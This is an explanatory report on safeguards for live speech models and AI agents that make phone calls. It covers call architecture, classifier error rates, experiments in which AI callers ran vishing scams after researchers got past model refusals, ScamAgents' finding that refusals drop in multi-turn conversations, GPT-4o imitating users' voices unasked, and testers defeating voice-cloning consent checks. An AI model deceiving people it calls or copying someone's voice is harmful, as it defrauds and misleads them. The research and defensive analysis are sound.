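# Safety policies for live speech models and AI agents that make phone calls

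## How live speech models and AI phone calls work

A live speech model is an AI model that takes in a person's speech and answers aloud, fast enough to hold a conversation. Companies use these models to build language tutors, assistants and customer service lines. A speech system that can also use tools, such as a calendar, a payment form or a telephone line, is a voice agent. Many voice agents answer calls, and some also place them. In 2018, Google introduced Duplex, which phones local businesses. Google now offers Duplex in its Gemini assistant, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*. A call that the agent places is an outbound call, and the person who answers it is the called person.

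Several companies handle a call between the model and the person called, and each could in principle prevent or end a harmful call. What each company can do depends on what it can observe and how early, which depends first on how the speech system works.

### Two designs

The older design links separate models in sequence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice used three: one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read it aloud.

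The chain is convenient for checking conversations because a developer can examine the transcript before the language model receives it, and the text of the reply before the synthesiser speaks it. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the chain where each stage needs to be visible, since an application can store the transcript, run policy checks, and produce speech only once it has an approved answer. However, the chain adds delay and loses information. Transcription removes tone and pacing, so a frightened caller and a bored one yield the same text if they use the same words.

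A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early example, GPT-4o, in which a single neural network processed all inputs and outputs. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.) Such a model can respond to how something was said, but it produces no intermediate text for a filter to read, so anyone who wants text must transcribe the audio.

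In OpenAI's Realtime API, the interface developers use to access several of its speech models, a separate model transcribes the user's speech. OpenAI calls this transcript "a rough guide" and warns that it may differ from the speech model's interpretation. A text filter that checks the transcript may therefore pass a harmless sentence while the speech model answers a different one. The newer GPT-Live-1 transcribes both sides itself, without a second model, but OpenAI still tells developers to expect mistakes, unfinished phrases and later corrections.

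The GPT-4o card mentions background noises, sound effects and replies in an unexpected voice, which even a perfect transcript would not show. To detect these, a developer needs a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as allowed or not allowed) that works on the sound itself.

### Taking turns and talking at once

GPT-4o could respond to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds, and in 320 on average, which OpenAI compared to human response times in conversation. But speech-to-speech systems of that generation still worked in turns, and a small separate program, the turn detector, had to estimate when the user had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an account from inside OpenAI, explains that the system cuts the user off if the detector acts too soon and becomes sluggish if it acts too late. Because the detector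 relied on silence, it could mistake a pause to think for the end of a turn.

People on the telephone murmur agreement while the other person talks, and they interrupt. A system that can listen and speak at the same time is called full-duplex. The leading current example is OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026. It has no turn detector in the audio path. The model processes incoming sound continuously while it produces its own, and many times per second it selects among speaking, listening, pausing, interrupting and calling a tool. It can say "mhmm" without taking over the conversation. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, in ChatGPT's paid tiers on 15 October and to developers on 19 November, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

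A chain of transcription, language model and synthesis can also be full-duplex. *DuplexCascade* (2026) presents such a chain, in which the language model outputs special control tokens that determine when the system talks, replacing an outside detector. Full-Duplex-Bench measures how often a system takes the floor, which it should rarely do when the speaker only pauses or murmurs, and nearly always do when the speaker has finished or interrupts. Averaged over these situations, the chain made better turn-taking decisions than the other open systems in the comparison. Developers can therefore build a system that handles overlapping speech and still produces intermediate text they can check, although the check takes time.

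Full-duplex speech creates a new difficulty for safety systems, whichever design produces it, because many are built for conversations made up of alternating messages. GPT-Live conversations have no such units, so OpenAI's server has to create them. Uberti and Malkani explain that the server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor. It keeps the newest message provisional, so the wording, the timing and even the identity of the speaker may change as more sound arrives. The server makes the message final only when one speaker has held the floor for long enough. Any live moderation therefore has to either check the provisional text, which may contain words that nobody said or attribute them to the wrong party, or wait for the final text and act late.

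### Handing work to other models

A model that must react several times a second has little time for long reasoning. GPT-Live therefore handles the conversation and delegates harder work, such as a web search or a change to a booking, to a background model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September, it let them choose the background model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists the company's GPT-6 Astra and a third party's model as options. The voice model can keep talking while the background model works.

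This division also splits responsibility for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model performs it. That is reassuring when the model is one of OpenAI's own flagships, but if a developer has attached some other model, the safety of the delegated work depends on training that OpenAI can't make promises about.

Delegation can also restore one benefit of the chain, a text that somebody can read before anyone hears it. In one of the two available modes, GPT-Live calls an OpenAI model and receives the result directly. In the other, the developer's application runs the background work and can validate, redact or discard a result before the voice model gets it. This check covers only the delegated result, not the rest of the conversation, and OpenAI notes that GPT-Live paraphrases the results it passes on. Silencing the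 voice does not cancel the task, so a booking or a payment continues in the background unless the application blocks it separately.

### The path of an outbound call

Suppose a dental practice wants to remind its patients of their appointments. It signs up with a calling platform, a company that connects voice agents to telephone numbers and lets customers run calls. The practice supplies a list of numbers and writes the agent's instructions: whom it represents, what it should ask, and what it may change in the diary. The practice knows more than anyone else will about the calls, including where the numbers came from and whether the patients gave any consent the law may require. It can prevent a call by not ordering it. If the customer is a fraudster, this safeguard is missing, and the other safeguards must make up for it. Even an honest customer does not fully control what the agent says.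 OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* tells developers that the model may paraphrase a greeting, add words to it, or remain silent.

The platform next asks the model's developer to start a session. For a direct call with GPT-Live, OpenAI requires the request to include the number to dial, the number to show as the caller's, and the login for the telephone provider that will carry the call. The same request contains the instructions and the choice of voice. The developer therefore has the script and the destination before the phone rings, and both sides of the conversation afterwards. OpenAI rejects the request if the organisation does not have outbound calling enabled, gives up after three minutes of ringing, and ends a connected call after two hours. In the Realtime API, it also runs classifiers over sessions and can halt those that break its rules on harmful content, according to OpenAI's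 *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). The developer mostly lacks context, because a reminder from a dentist and one from somebody posing as a dentist can have the same wording.

While the call runs, the calling platform can keep a second connection open to the session. The platform's server uses it to receive transcripts, copies of the audio, and notices that the telephone is ringing or that someone has answered. The server can also send the model a corrective instruction, transfer the call or hang up. It can mute or delay the model's speech only if the platform relays the sound itself. If the sound travels directly between OpenAI and the telephone provider, the server can only react to what has already been said. A platform can also compare one customer's calls with each other, since behavior that looks innocent in a single call may look suspicious when it recurs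 across a thousand.

The call then reaches the originating telephone company, which puts it onto the public network. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), summarises the US rules requiring this company to know its customers and take effective measures to keep illegal calls off its network. The company can refuse a customer or block calls. It also attaches a digital signature showing how far it vouches for the caller's right to use the number, which is the first step in caller authentication. It usually relies on customer records, phone numbers and traffic volumes rather than the words spoken. Its direct customer may be the calling platform, in which case it has no direct view of the dental practice.

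The call may then cross the networks of intermediate companies, including a gateway company if it comes from abroad, before it reaches the company that serves the person being called. Each of these companies must take reasonable steps to ensure that the company immediately before it is not sending a high volume of illegal traffic. The signature system works only on internet-based networks, so some calls arrive without a signature. If there is one, the last company verifies it and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

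The person being called sees a number, perhaps with a name or a warning, and hears a voice. They can hang up, which is the most certain way to stop a call. But they have the least information of any party, because they can't see the agent's instructions, the customer record, or the other calls the same agent is making.

### Why a call differs from a text chat

A chat service can hold a written reply until a check finishes, and can remove it from the screen if a later check fails. On a call, a correction can stop the next sentence but cannot "retract audio the caller has already heard", according to OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server*. An application can hold each stretch of speech until it is approved, but this adds delay, and replies must come within a fraction of a second for the conversation to feel natural. Actions are easier to control than speech because a payment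 can wait for a check without causing an awkward silence. But if the person called has already read out a bank code, they cannot take it back.

The second difference is that a person who types into a chatbot has normally opened an account, accepted the provider's terms, and knows that software will answer, while the called person has done none of this. OpenAI's usage policies forbid developers to use its output for spam or deception, and require them to make clear to end users that they are dealing with AI unless the context makes it obvious. If a developer ignores these rules, the called person may think the voice is human, and has no account with the AI company through which to report the call.

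AI agents can call far more people than a human telemarketer, who holds one conversation at a time. With GPT-Live, OpenAI states, "Each creation request places a new call", and software can send these requests in quick succession, within any limits the developer, the platform and the telephone company enforce. OpenAI warns against automatic retries because a program that repeats a request after a lost connection may call the same person twice. Cost does little to limit the number of calls. At OpenAI's price of $0.05 per minute, the voice layer for a thousand three-minute calls costs $150, before charges for the background model and the telephone line. Mistaken or malicious instructions can therefore reach many people before anyone complains.

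### Measuring a classifier's mistakes

At that volume nobody can listen to every call, so most of the checks along the path rely on classifiers. Three numbers measure how well a classifier works. In an example set of 1,000 calls, 20 are scams and 980 are honest. A scam detector flags 16 of the scams and 49 of the honest calls.

Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest calls that raise one, here 49 out of 980, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 16 out of 65, or about 25 per cent. About three in four alarms are therefore false, even though 95 per cent of honest calls raise no alarm.

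The reason is that honest calls are so much more common. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of scams among all calls, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the same detector screens 1,000 calls of which 200 are scams, it catches 160 scams and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 honest calls, so its precision rises to 80 per cent. The increase comes entirely from the higher proportion of scams. A precision figure from a test set with many scams is therefore a poor guide to precision on an ordinary telephone line, where scams may be far rarer, unless the testers also report the false-alarm rate.

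Most classifiers have an adjustable threshold, and lowering it raises recall but also causes more false alarms. Where to set it depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only sends a recording to a human reviewer, a platform can tolerate many false alarms. If it ends the call, a platform with 100,000 honest calls a day and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will hang up on 5,000 of them.

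## What AI callers have achieved in scam experiments

Vishing, or voice phishing, means using a phone call to trick someone into giving up information or money. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether a voice agent could replace the human scammer. The agent would have to win the trust of whoever answers and then, in many scams, act on what it learns, for example by logging in to a bank account while the victim is still on the line. For ethical reasons the experiments don't use real victims, and each tests only part of a scam.

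### Persuading the person who answers

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested persuasion over real telephone lines. The team built a voice agent called ViKing in the older, chained design, using commercial parts: Google's transcription, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, ready-made synthetic ElevenLabs voices and Twilio phone numbers. In an early pilot, the language model refused to deceive anyone, but the team got past the refusal.

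The researchers recruited 240 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked each to play the secretary of a fictitious company. Participants had a sheet of public and sensitive facts about the company and took three calls from ViKing. In two harmless calls, ViKing posed as a courier and a possible business partner. In the other call, the attack, it posed as the head of a partner company and asked for the chief executive's direct phone number, as IT support and asked for the secretary's username and password, or as the personnel department and asked for the secretary's social security number. Participants did not know that the callers were AI, or which call was the attack.

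The experiment ran in four waves of 60 new participants, with clearer instructions each time to protect information.

| Wave | Instructions to participants | Disclosed the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| 2 | Also, secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| 3 | Also, examples of sensitive information, including passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) |
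| 4 | A new video that urged care and mentioned earlier phone attacks on the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Overall, 124 of the 240 participants (52 per cent) gave the secret away. The effect of the warnings depended on what the caller wanted. In wave 1, 18 of 20 participants disclosed the chief executive's number, and 17 of 20 still did after the general warning in wave 2. Only 8 of 20 did when the instructions named direct phone numbers as sensitive. For passwords, the general warning was enough to reduce disclosure from 14 of 20 to 8 of 20. These results are uncertain because each group had only 20 people, but participants seem to have protected what they recognised as a secret, and many seem not to have thought of a phone number as one.

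According to the paper, participants flatly refused in 25.83 per cent of the scam calls, but the figures in its table add up to 61 calls, or 25.4 per cent. Another 48 participants put the caller off, for instance by suggesting that the caller speak to a colleague or email the company's general address. Three gave false information, and technical faults spoiled four calls.

It is hard to say whether people would guard real secrets better. The data were invented, so participants lost nothing by disclosing them, and their role was to be helpful on the phone. But participants in the last wave had heard minutes earlier that criminals were phoning the company, a warning few employees get just before a real attack. The downward trend is more reliable than any single rate, although the team recruited the waves one after another instead of assigning people at random.

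ViKing is also an old system. In a quarter of the calls, its replies took more than 2.1 seconds on average, and it tended to interrupt people who were spelling out a password. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82 per cent of participants said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges, so many must have disclosed the secret to a caller they believed was AI. Those who found the voice more realistic were somewhat more likely to have disclosed the secret. A full-duplex model with faster replies might therefore do better, but we can't estimate by how much from ViKing's results.

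Figueiredo and colleagues had no human callers for comparison. Two other experiments compared AI with people and got opposite results. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied *romance-baiting*, a scam in which the fraudster builds a relationship before exploiting it. Participants conversed for seven days with human partners and with language models that posed as human. The partner then asked them to download and try an app. Compliance was 46 per cent for the AI partners and 18 per cent for the human partners. Participants also reported more trust in the AI. But the AI partners had a week to be attentive, which a caller does not have, and trying an app is a smaller step than sending money.

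In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice for political persuasion and found it less effective than a human voice. More than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, voiced by either the AI or a human. OpenAI then measured the change in their hypothetical party preference. AI conversations shifted opinion 65 per cent as much as human conversations, and AI clips 78 per cent as much as human clips. A week later, the AI's effects were close to zero, at 0.8 per cent for conversations and −0.72 per cent for clips. OpenAI classed the voice model as low risk for persuasion.

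This does not mean that an AI fraudster would take 65 per cent of what a human fraudster takes, because the study averaged the change of opinion over all participants, whereas a fraudster needs only a few people to act. A caller who gets a bank code from one person in 100 and leaves the rest unmoved would score badly in the study but do well as a fraudster. The victim also needs to believe the story for only a few minutes. It makes no difference if they stop believing it a week later, because the money has already gone.

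The reasons for complying also differ. In a political conversation the listener weighs a view against their own, but a fraudster lies about who is calling and asks for something a real bank or employer might ask for. The victim may comply out of duty or politeness without changing their mind about anything. When ViKing's participants explained why they had or had not shared information, the most common answer, from 35 per cent, was that they felt somewhat obliged or interested.

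### Carrying out the theft

A scam caller who steals a password also needs to use it before the victim becomes suspicious. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether an AI agent could do this. They connected GPT-4o, speaking in real time, to a web browser and gave it instructions for five scams. They used real websites, including Gmail and Bank of America, and checked by hand whether each login or transfer had gone through.

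A researcher played the victim, a credulous person who handed over passwords and security codes on request. The success rates therefore measure how often the agent could complete the scam with a cooperative victim, not how many people would fall for the call. The team ran each scam only five times and reported time and cost just for the successful runs. The last column in the table below is a rough correction that assumes a failed run costs as much as a successful one.

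| Scam | Successes | Call time | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail login theft | 3 of 5 (60%) | 112 s | $0.28 | $0.47 |
| Instagram login theft | 2 of 5 (40%) | 77 s | $0.19 | $0.48 |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 2 of 5 (40%) | 122 s | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| Gift card, posing as a tax official | 1 of 5 (20%) | 86 s | $0.17 | $0.85 |
| Bank transfer | 1 of 5 (20%) | 183 s | $2.51 | $12.55 |

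The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 runs, or 36 per cent. Five runs of each scam are too few to rank the scams by success rate. For a scam that succeeded once in five runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is from below 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. But one success is enough to show that an agent can carry out a scam, and the bank transfer is the most impressive example. The agent made 26 separate moves in the browser in about three minutes, recovered from several that failed, and kept up the conversation when it needed the security code.

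Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords, and others from the bank's complicated website. Fang and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what later agents can do. That seems right, since better speech recognition and browser tools would remove both kinds of failure.

A real victim would also hesitate and ask questions, and the agent would have to stay in its role. Badhe (2025) tested this in *ScamAgents* with simulated victims, which were simple scripted programs with three temperaments (compliant, sceptical and cautious). They exchanged text with an agent built on GPT-4, Claude 3.7 or Llama 3 70B. The agent attempted five kinds of scam, including fake prizes and fake job offers. Badhe's design includes a speech synthesiser, but the tests did not use it, and they involved no phone calls or human participants.

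A run counted as a full success if the agent completed all four of its subtasks, which included gaining trust and eliciting sensitive information, without a refusal or a breakdown. The reported rates range from 43 to 74 per cent, depending on the model and the scam. They need some caution even as simulation results, because Badhe reports 20 runs for each combination of model and scam, but most of the published percentages (59, 61 and 54, for example) are not multiples of five, as 20 runs would produce.

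The models' refusals are more informative. They refused 84 to 100 per cent of the time when a single message asked for the scam, but only 17 to 32 per cent of the time when the agent ran a whole conversation. Five human raters also scored 50 of the agent's transcripts and 50 from real scam calls for persuasiveness, giving the agent's 3.6 out of 5 and the real ones 3.9. However, the raters were judging written text and were not themselves the targets of a scam.

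*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices in scam calls, says ViKing and ScamAgents both established that AI vishing is feasible and scalable. ViKing does show that it is feasible, and its costs partly support the claim that it is scalable. ScamAgents shows that language models will write a scammer's side of the conversation, which is a weaker result.

### The cost of a successful scam

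If a call costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a fraudster needs 1/*p* calls on average for each success, so

cost per success = *c* / *p*.

The average scam call in the ViKing experiment lasted 109 seconds and cost $0.385, with the synthetic voice making up 72 per cent of the cost. At that price, each success cost an average of $0.50 at the first wave's disclosure rate of 77 per cent, and about $1.17 at the last wave's rate of 33 per cent.

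The success rate is by far the more uncertain of the two. ViKing called volunteers who were expecting a call, and the researchers excluded those whose voicemail answered. A fraudster calls strangers, many of whom will not pick up or will hang up at once. These failed calls cost little because they are short, but the fraudster's success rate could be a hundredth of ViKing's or less.

The next table shows the cost per success for three prices. The lowest, $0.12, is an estimate for a current system. It combines 109 seconds at OpenAI's GPT-Live rate of $0.05 per minute with the $0.03 that ViKing's telephone line cost, and excludes the cost of any background model. The highest is the price of the successful bank transfer in Fang and colleagues' test.

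| Success rate | $0.12 per call | $0.385 per call | $2.51 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (ViKing, wave 1) | $0.16 | $0.50 | $3.27 |
| 33% (ViKing, wave 4) | $0.36 | $1.16 | $7.53 |
| 1% | $12 | $38.50 | $251 |
| 0.1% | $120 | $385 | $2,510 |

Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that awareness could deter attackers because it more than doubled the cost of a success in their experiment. That is doubtful, since the increase was 66 cents, which would matter only to a fraudster who makes about a dollar per victim. At ViKing's price, a fraudster who steals $1,000 from each victim breaks even if one call in roughly 2,600 succeeds.

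The calculation leaves out a fraudster's other costs, such as lists of phone numbers, money laundering, and new accounts to replace those that companies close. Replacing accounts may matter more than the price of calls. If 0.1 per cent of calls succeed and a platform closes each account after 100 calls, the fraudster needs ten accounts per victim on average.

### Fraud outside the laboratory

The experiments show that an AI can carry on a scam call and, separately, that it can carry out a theft. Evidence of how often criminals use AI callers has to come from complaint records and police cases, which contain a lot about cloned voices but very little about AI callers that converse.

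The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first edition to count AI-related complaints separately. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, about 2 per cent of the total, and their losses came to $893 million, about 4 per cent of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses, and often used AI to generate chat messages or fake videos of celebrities. The category most relevant to phone calls is the distress scam, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Losses from these scams were just over $5 million. The FBI has no category for calls in which an AI conducted the conversation.

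The FBI labels a complaint in these figures as AI-related only if the person complaining mentions AI, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The total is probably too low because it leaves out victims who never suspected a synthetic voice, although it may also include people who mistook a good human mimic for a clone. The FBI did not collect this figure in earlier years, so it doesn't show a trend.

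beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a much larger estimate from the Consumer Federation of America, which puts the cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. The federation scaled up the FBI's data to account for unreported crimes. Its figures for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have used the same multiplier for both. If so, the estimate contains no new evidence about AI.

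In the criminal cases, too, scammers reportedly used AI to copy a voice. Cole's *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (2026) reports that in October a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in the cloned voice of a member of the sheriff's office. Cole also mentions similar frauds in Georgia and Pennsylvania, but the reports from there do not explicitly refer to cloning. In Greece, police broke up a gang that had cloned the voices of its victims' relatives and taken more than €1 million, according to Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026). Police arrested two people, and the case file names four more, according to Skai.gr's *ΕΛ.ΑΣ.: Εξαρθρώθηκε σπείρα που χρησιμοποιούσε AI για να κλωνοποιεί φωνές συγγενών* (2026). In the largest of these frauds, in February 2026, criminals cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a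 private bank transferred $108 million, according to another outlet's report that Cole recounts.

A cloned voice can reach a victim through a recording, such as a voicemail or the robocall that imitated President Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, but a recording can't answer questions. A human fraudster can also talk live through software that changes their voice into someone else's, but each conversation still needs a person. Only an interactive AI caller, which composes its own replies, removes that limit. ViKing was such a caller, but it used ready-made voices and didn't imitate anyone the participants knew. The experiments have thus tested AI callers only without voice cloning, and the police cases document cloning but don't show that an AI held the conversation. It is unknown how much more dangerous an AI caller with a cloned voice would be.

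In a July 2026 warning about criminals who pose as its staff, the FBI said that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to a known contact's. But the schemes it described relied on AI-generated videos, fake websites and impersonators on messaging apps. In 2024, Fang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, autonomous voice scams were not in wide use because the technology was too limited. That explanation is much weaker now that any developer can rent a full-duplex model by the minute. If such scams have since become common, they could easily be missing from the complaint figures, which depend on victims recognising that the caller was an AI.

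## Stopping a model from copying a person's voice

While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, although ChatGPT had no feature for this. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* describes one example, in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued the sentence in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI called these incidents rare, but they show that a speech-to-speech model can clone voices (produce speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of that person) even if its developer never offers cloning as a product. On a phone call, the model receives such a recording whenever the other person speaks.

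OpenAI did not publish a cause, but the model's design suggests one. GPT-4o generates sound piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of everything before it, including the user's speech. If the model continues the user's side of the conversation by mistake, it may well do so in the user's voice. This requires some internal record of how the user sounds, which speech models appear to have. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) treats this as a privacy problem because a full-duplex model's internal states continue to encode who is speaking, regardless of what the person says.

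### Preset voices

OpenAI's main safeguard is to let the model speak only in preset synthetic voices that the company has approved in advance. OpenAI cast actors for ChatGPT's first five voices in 2023. According to its *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), more than 400 voice and screen actors applied within a week, the casting team shortlisted 14, and the five chosen recorded in San Francisco that summer. OpenAI pays the five actors for as long as it uses their voices.

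The preset voices were also made by cloning. Voice Engine, the model behind ChatGPT's original voice mode, can reproduce a speaker from 15 seconds of speech, and OpenAI had actors record samples of that length for the six voices it first offered to developers. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) announced that GPT-4o would also speak only in preset voices.

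GPT-4o takes its voice from a sample in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation. In the later stage of training, OpenAI showed the model examples of ideal replies in the sample's voice, so it learned to copy that voice rather than the user's. The model can still copy voices, so the protection depends on OpenAI controlling the sample.

Training makes a wrong voice unlikely but can't rule it out, so OpenAI added a separate classifier. It checks the audio as GPT-4o produces it and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset. Neither measure prevents an agent from using an approved voice to lie about who it is, as ViKing did with ready-made voices.

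### How a program can recognise a voice

OpenAI has not published its classifier's design. Systems that check whether two recordings come from the same speaker usually start with a neural network that turns each recording into a list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. *ECAPA-TDNN* (2020) introduced one standard network, and the version that *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) uses produces 192 numbers per recording. The network is trained to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person, whatever the words, and dissimilar ones for recordings of different people.

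The program then compares the two embeddings, **a** and **b**, by their cosine similarity:

sim(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each voice has only two numbers and the preset is (3, 4). A clip at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a clip at (5, 0) scores 15 / 25 = 0.60. With a threshold of 0.70, the program passes the first clip and blocks the second.

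Two recordings of the same person rarely get a similarity score close to 1. *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (2023) reports averages between 0.64 and 0.70 for a version of ECAPA-TDNN, depending on the group of speakers. *SIG-VC* (2021) found about 0.6 to be a good threshold for telling whether two clips share a speaker. For *Alania-2*, a Turkish speech synthesiser for telephone assistants, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for accepting synthetic training clips at 0.45, or 0.35 when the clip followed an instruction about style. A threshold therefore means little outside the network and kind of speech it was set for.

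*Enkidu* (2025) describes a common way to choose the threshold. The tester scores many pairs of recordings whose speakers are known, then picks the threshold at which the share of different-speaker pairs that pass equals the share of same-speaker pairs that fail. That share is called the equal error rate, and it was 0.87 per cent for the larger ECAPA-TDNN network on a standard test set.

Even with an equal error rate below 1 per cent, the balance between false alarms and misses may be a bad one for live speech. The next table uses invented scores for 100,000 short stretches of speech in the right preset voice and 1,000 in some other voice. Both sets of scores follow bell curves, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.06 for the right voice, and a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.12 for other voices.

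| Threshold | Wrong voices caught, of 1,000 | Right voice blocked, of 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 952 | 2 | 99.8% |
| 0.55 | 981 | 43 | 95.8% |
| 0.60 | 994 | 621 | 61.5% |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 20,233 | 4.7% |

At a setting of 0.60, the two error rates are equal, at about 0.6 per cent. Yet more than a third of the blocks at that setting are mistakes, because the right voice is much more common than imitations. Catching the last six imitations requires almost 20,000 more blocks.

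The classifier also has many chances to make an error during a conversation. If it checks every three seconds, it makes 200 checks in ten minutes of model speech. With a false-alarm rate of *f* per check and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>200</sup>, which is 0.3 per cent at a threshold of 0.50, 8 per cent at 0.55 and 71 per cent at 0.60. The true figures would be lower because real errors cluster, with the same odd stretch of sound affecting several checks in a row. Still, a developer who ends the conversation at the first alarm needs a far lower error rate than the benchmark figures suggest.

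Waiting for more speech before judging would help, but the listener may hear the imitation in the meantime. In *ERes2NetV2* (2024), ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate was 1.27 per cent on three-second clips and 1.95 per cent on two-second clips. Expressive speech is even harder to judge. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, cites an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which ten voice actresses read the same text as five different characters. The equal error rate was 2.6 per cent within one style and 25.1 per cent across styles. A detector could therefore flag a preset voice that changes character to tell a story, even if it isn't imitating anybody.

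Saygili and colleagues keep a reference clip, an average embedding and a pitch range for each of their two built-in voices. When in use, the system rejects speech whose pitch falls outside the voice's range, which is 109.1 to 131.6 hertz for the male voice. Pitch is quick to measure, but this check would miss an imitation of anyone who speaks at about the same pitch.

### What OpenAI's tests found

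OpenAI reports that its GPT-4o classifier had a recall of 1.0 in every language, with a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The test set contained speech in other preset voices, various human recordings, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. The last group is the most relevant because it contains examples of the actual fault.

A recall of 1.0 is more reassuring the more samples were tested, but OpenAI does not give the number. If a classifier misses none of *n* samples, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 3 per cent for 100 samples and 0.3 per cent for 1,000. The test also measured deviations that OpenAI considered "meaningful", so a slight drift towards the user's voice may not have counted.

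Estimating how often the classifier wrongly ends a conversation requires knowing how common deviations were in the test, which OpenAI doesn't state either. If half of the test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 with perfect recall implies false alarms in 4.2 per cent of the conversations without one, or one in 24. If a tenth did, it implies 0.46 per cent, or one in 216. OpenAI acknowledges that the system disconnects more conversations than necessary when people speak languages other than English. It regards this as a problem of product quality, which is fair for a chat in an app, but a patient cut off during a call from a clinic's agent may not know whom to call back.

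OpenAI has published less about voices in GPT-Live. A red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults, tested the model with all outside safeguards switched off. OpenAI lists voice cloning and impersonation among the areas that were "policy-compliant by default", and it focused its mitigations on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The result is somewhat reassuring, because the model behaved acceptably without a classifier. However, OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate. A red team could also easily miss a fault like GPT-4o's, which appeared rarely and when nobody was trying to cause it.

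### Products that clone voices on request

Many companies openly sell voice cloning for dubbing, narration, or a brand's customer service voice. Their difficulty is confirming that the person in the recording has agreed to the cloning.

*Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes an examination of six voice-cloning services that March by Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked customers to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to the voice. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required no more than a name or an email address to open an account.

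The other two services, Resemble AI and Descript, asked for more. Resemble AI required the customer to record the voice live, but according to NBC Miami the testers easily got round this with a recording. Descript required customers to record a specific statement of consent. NBC Miami called this safeguard somewhat effective, since the statement is hard to fake except with a clone from another service. A year earlier, other researchers had got past the required statements at Descript, Invideo AI and Veed (Michigan Public, 2024). A recorded statement seems to hinder casual impersonators, but a determined one can clone the voice on a service with weaker checks and use the clone to fake the statement.

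Consumer Reports wants companies to ask for a script unique to each request, to take credit card details so that a fraudulent recording can be traced to a customer, and to block phrases typical of scams. It also recommends watermarking the audio.

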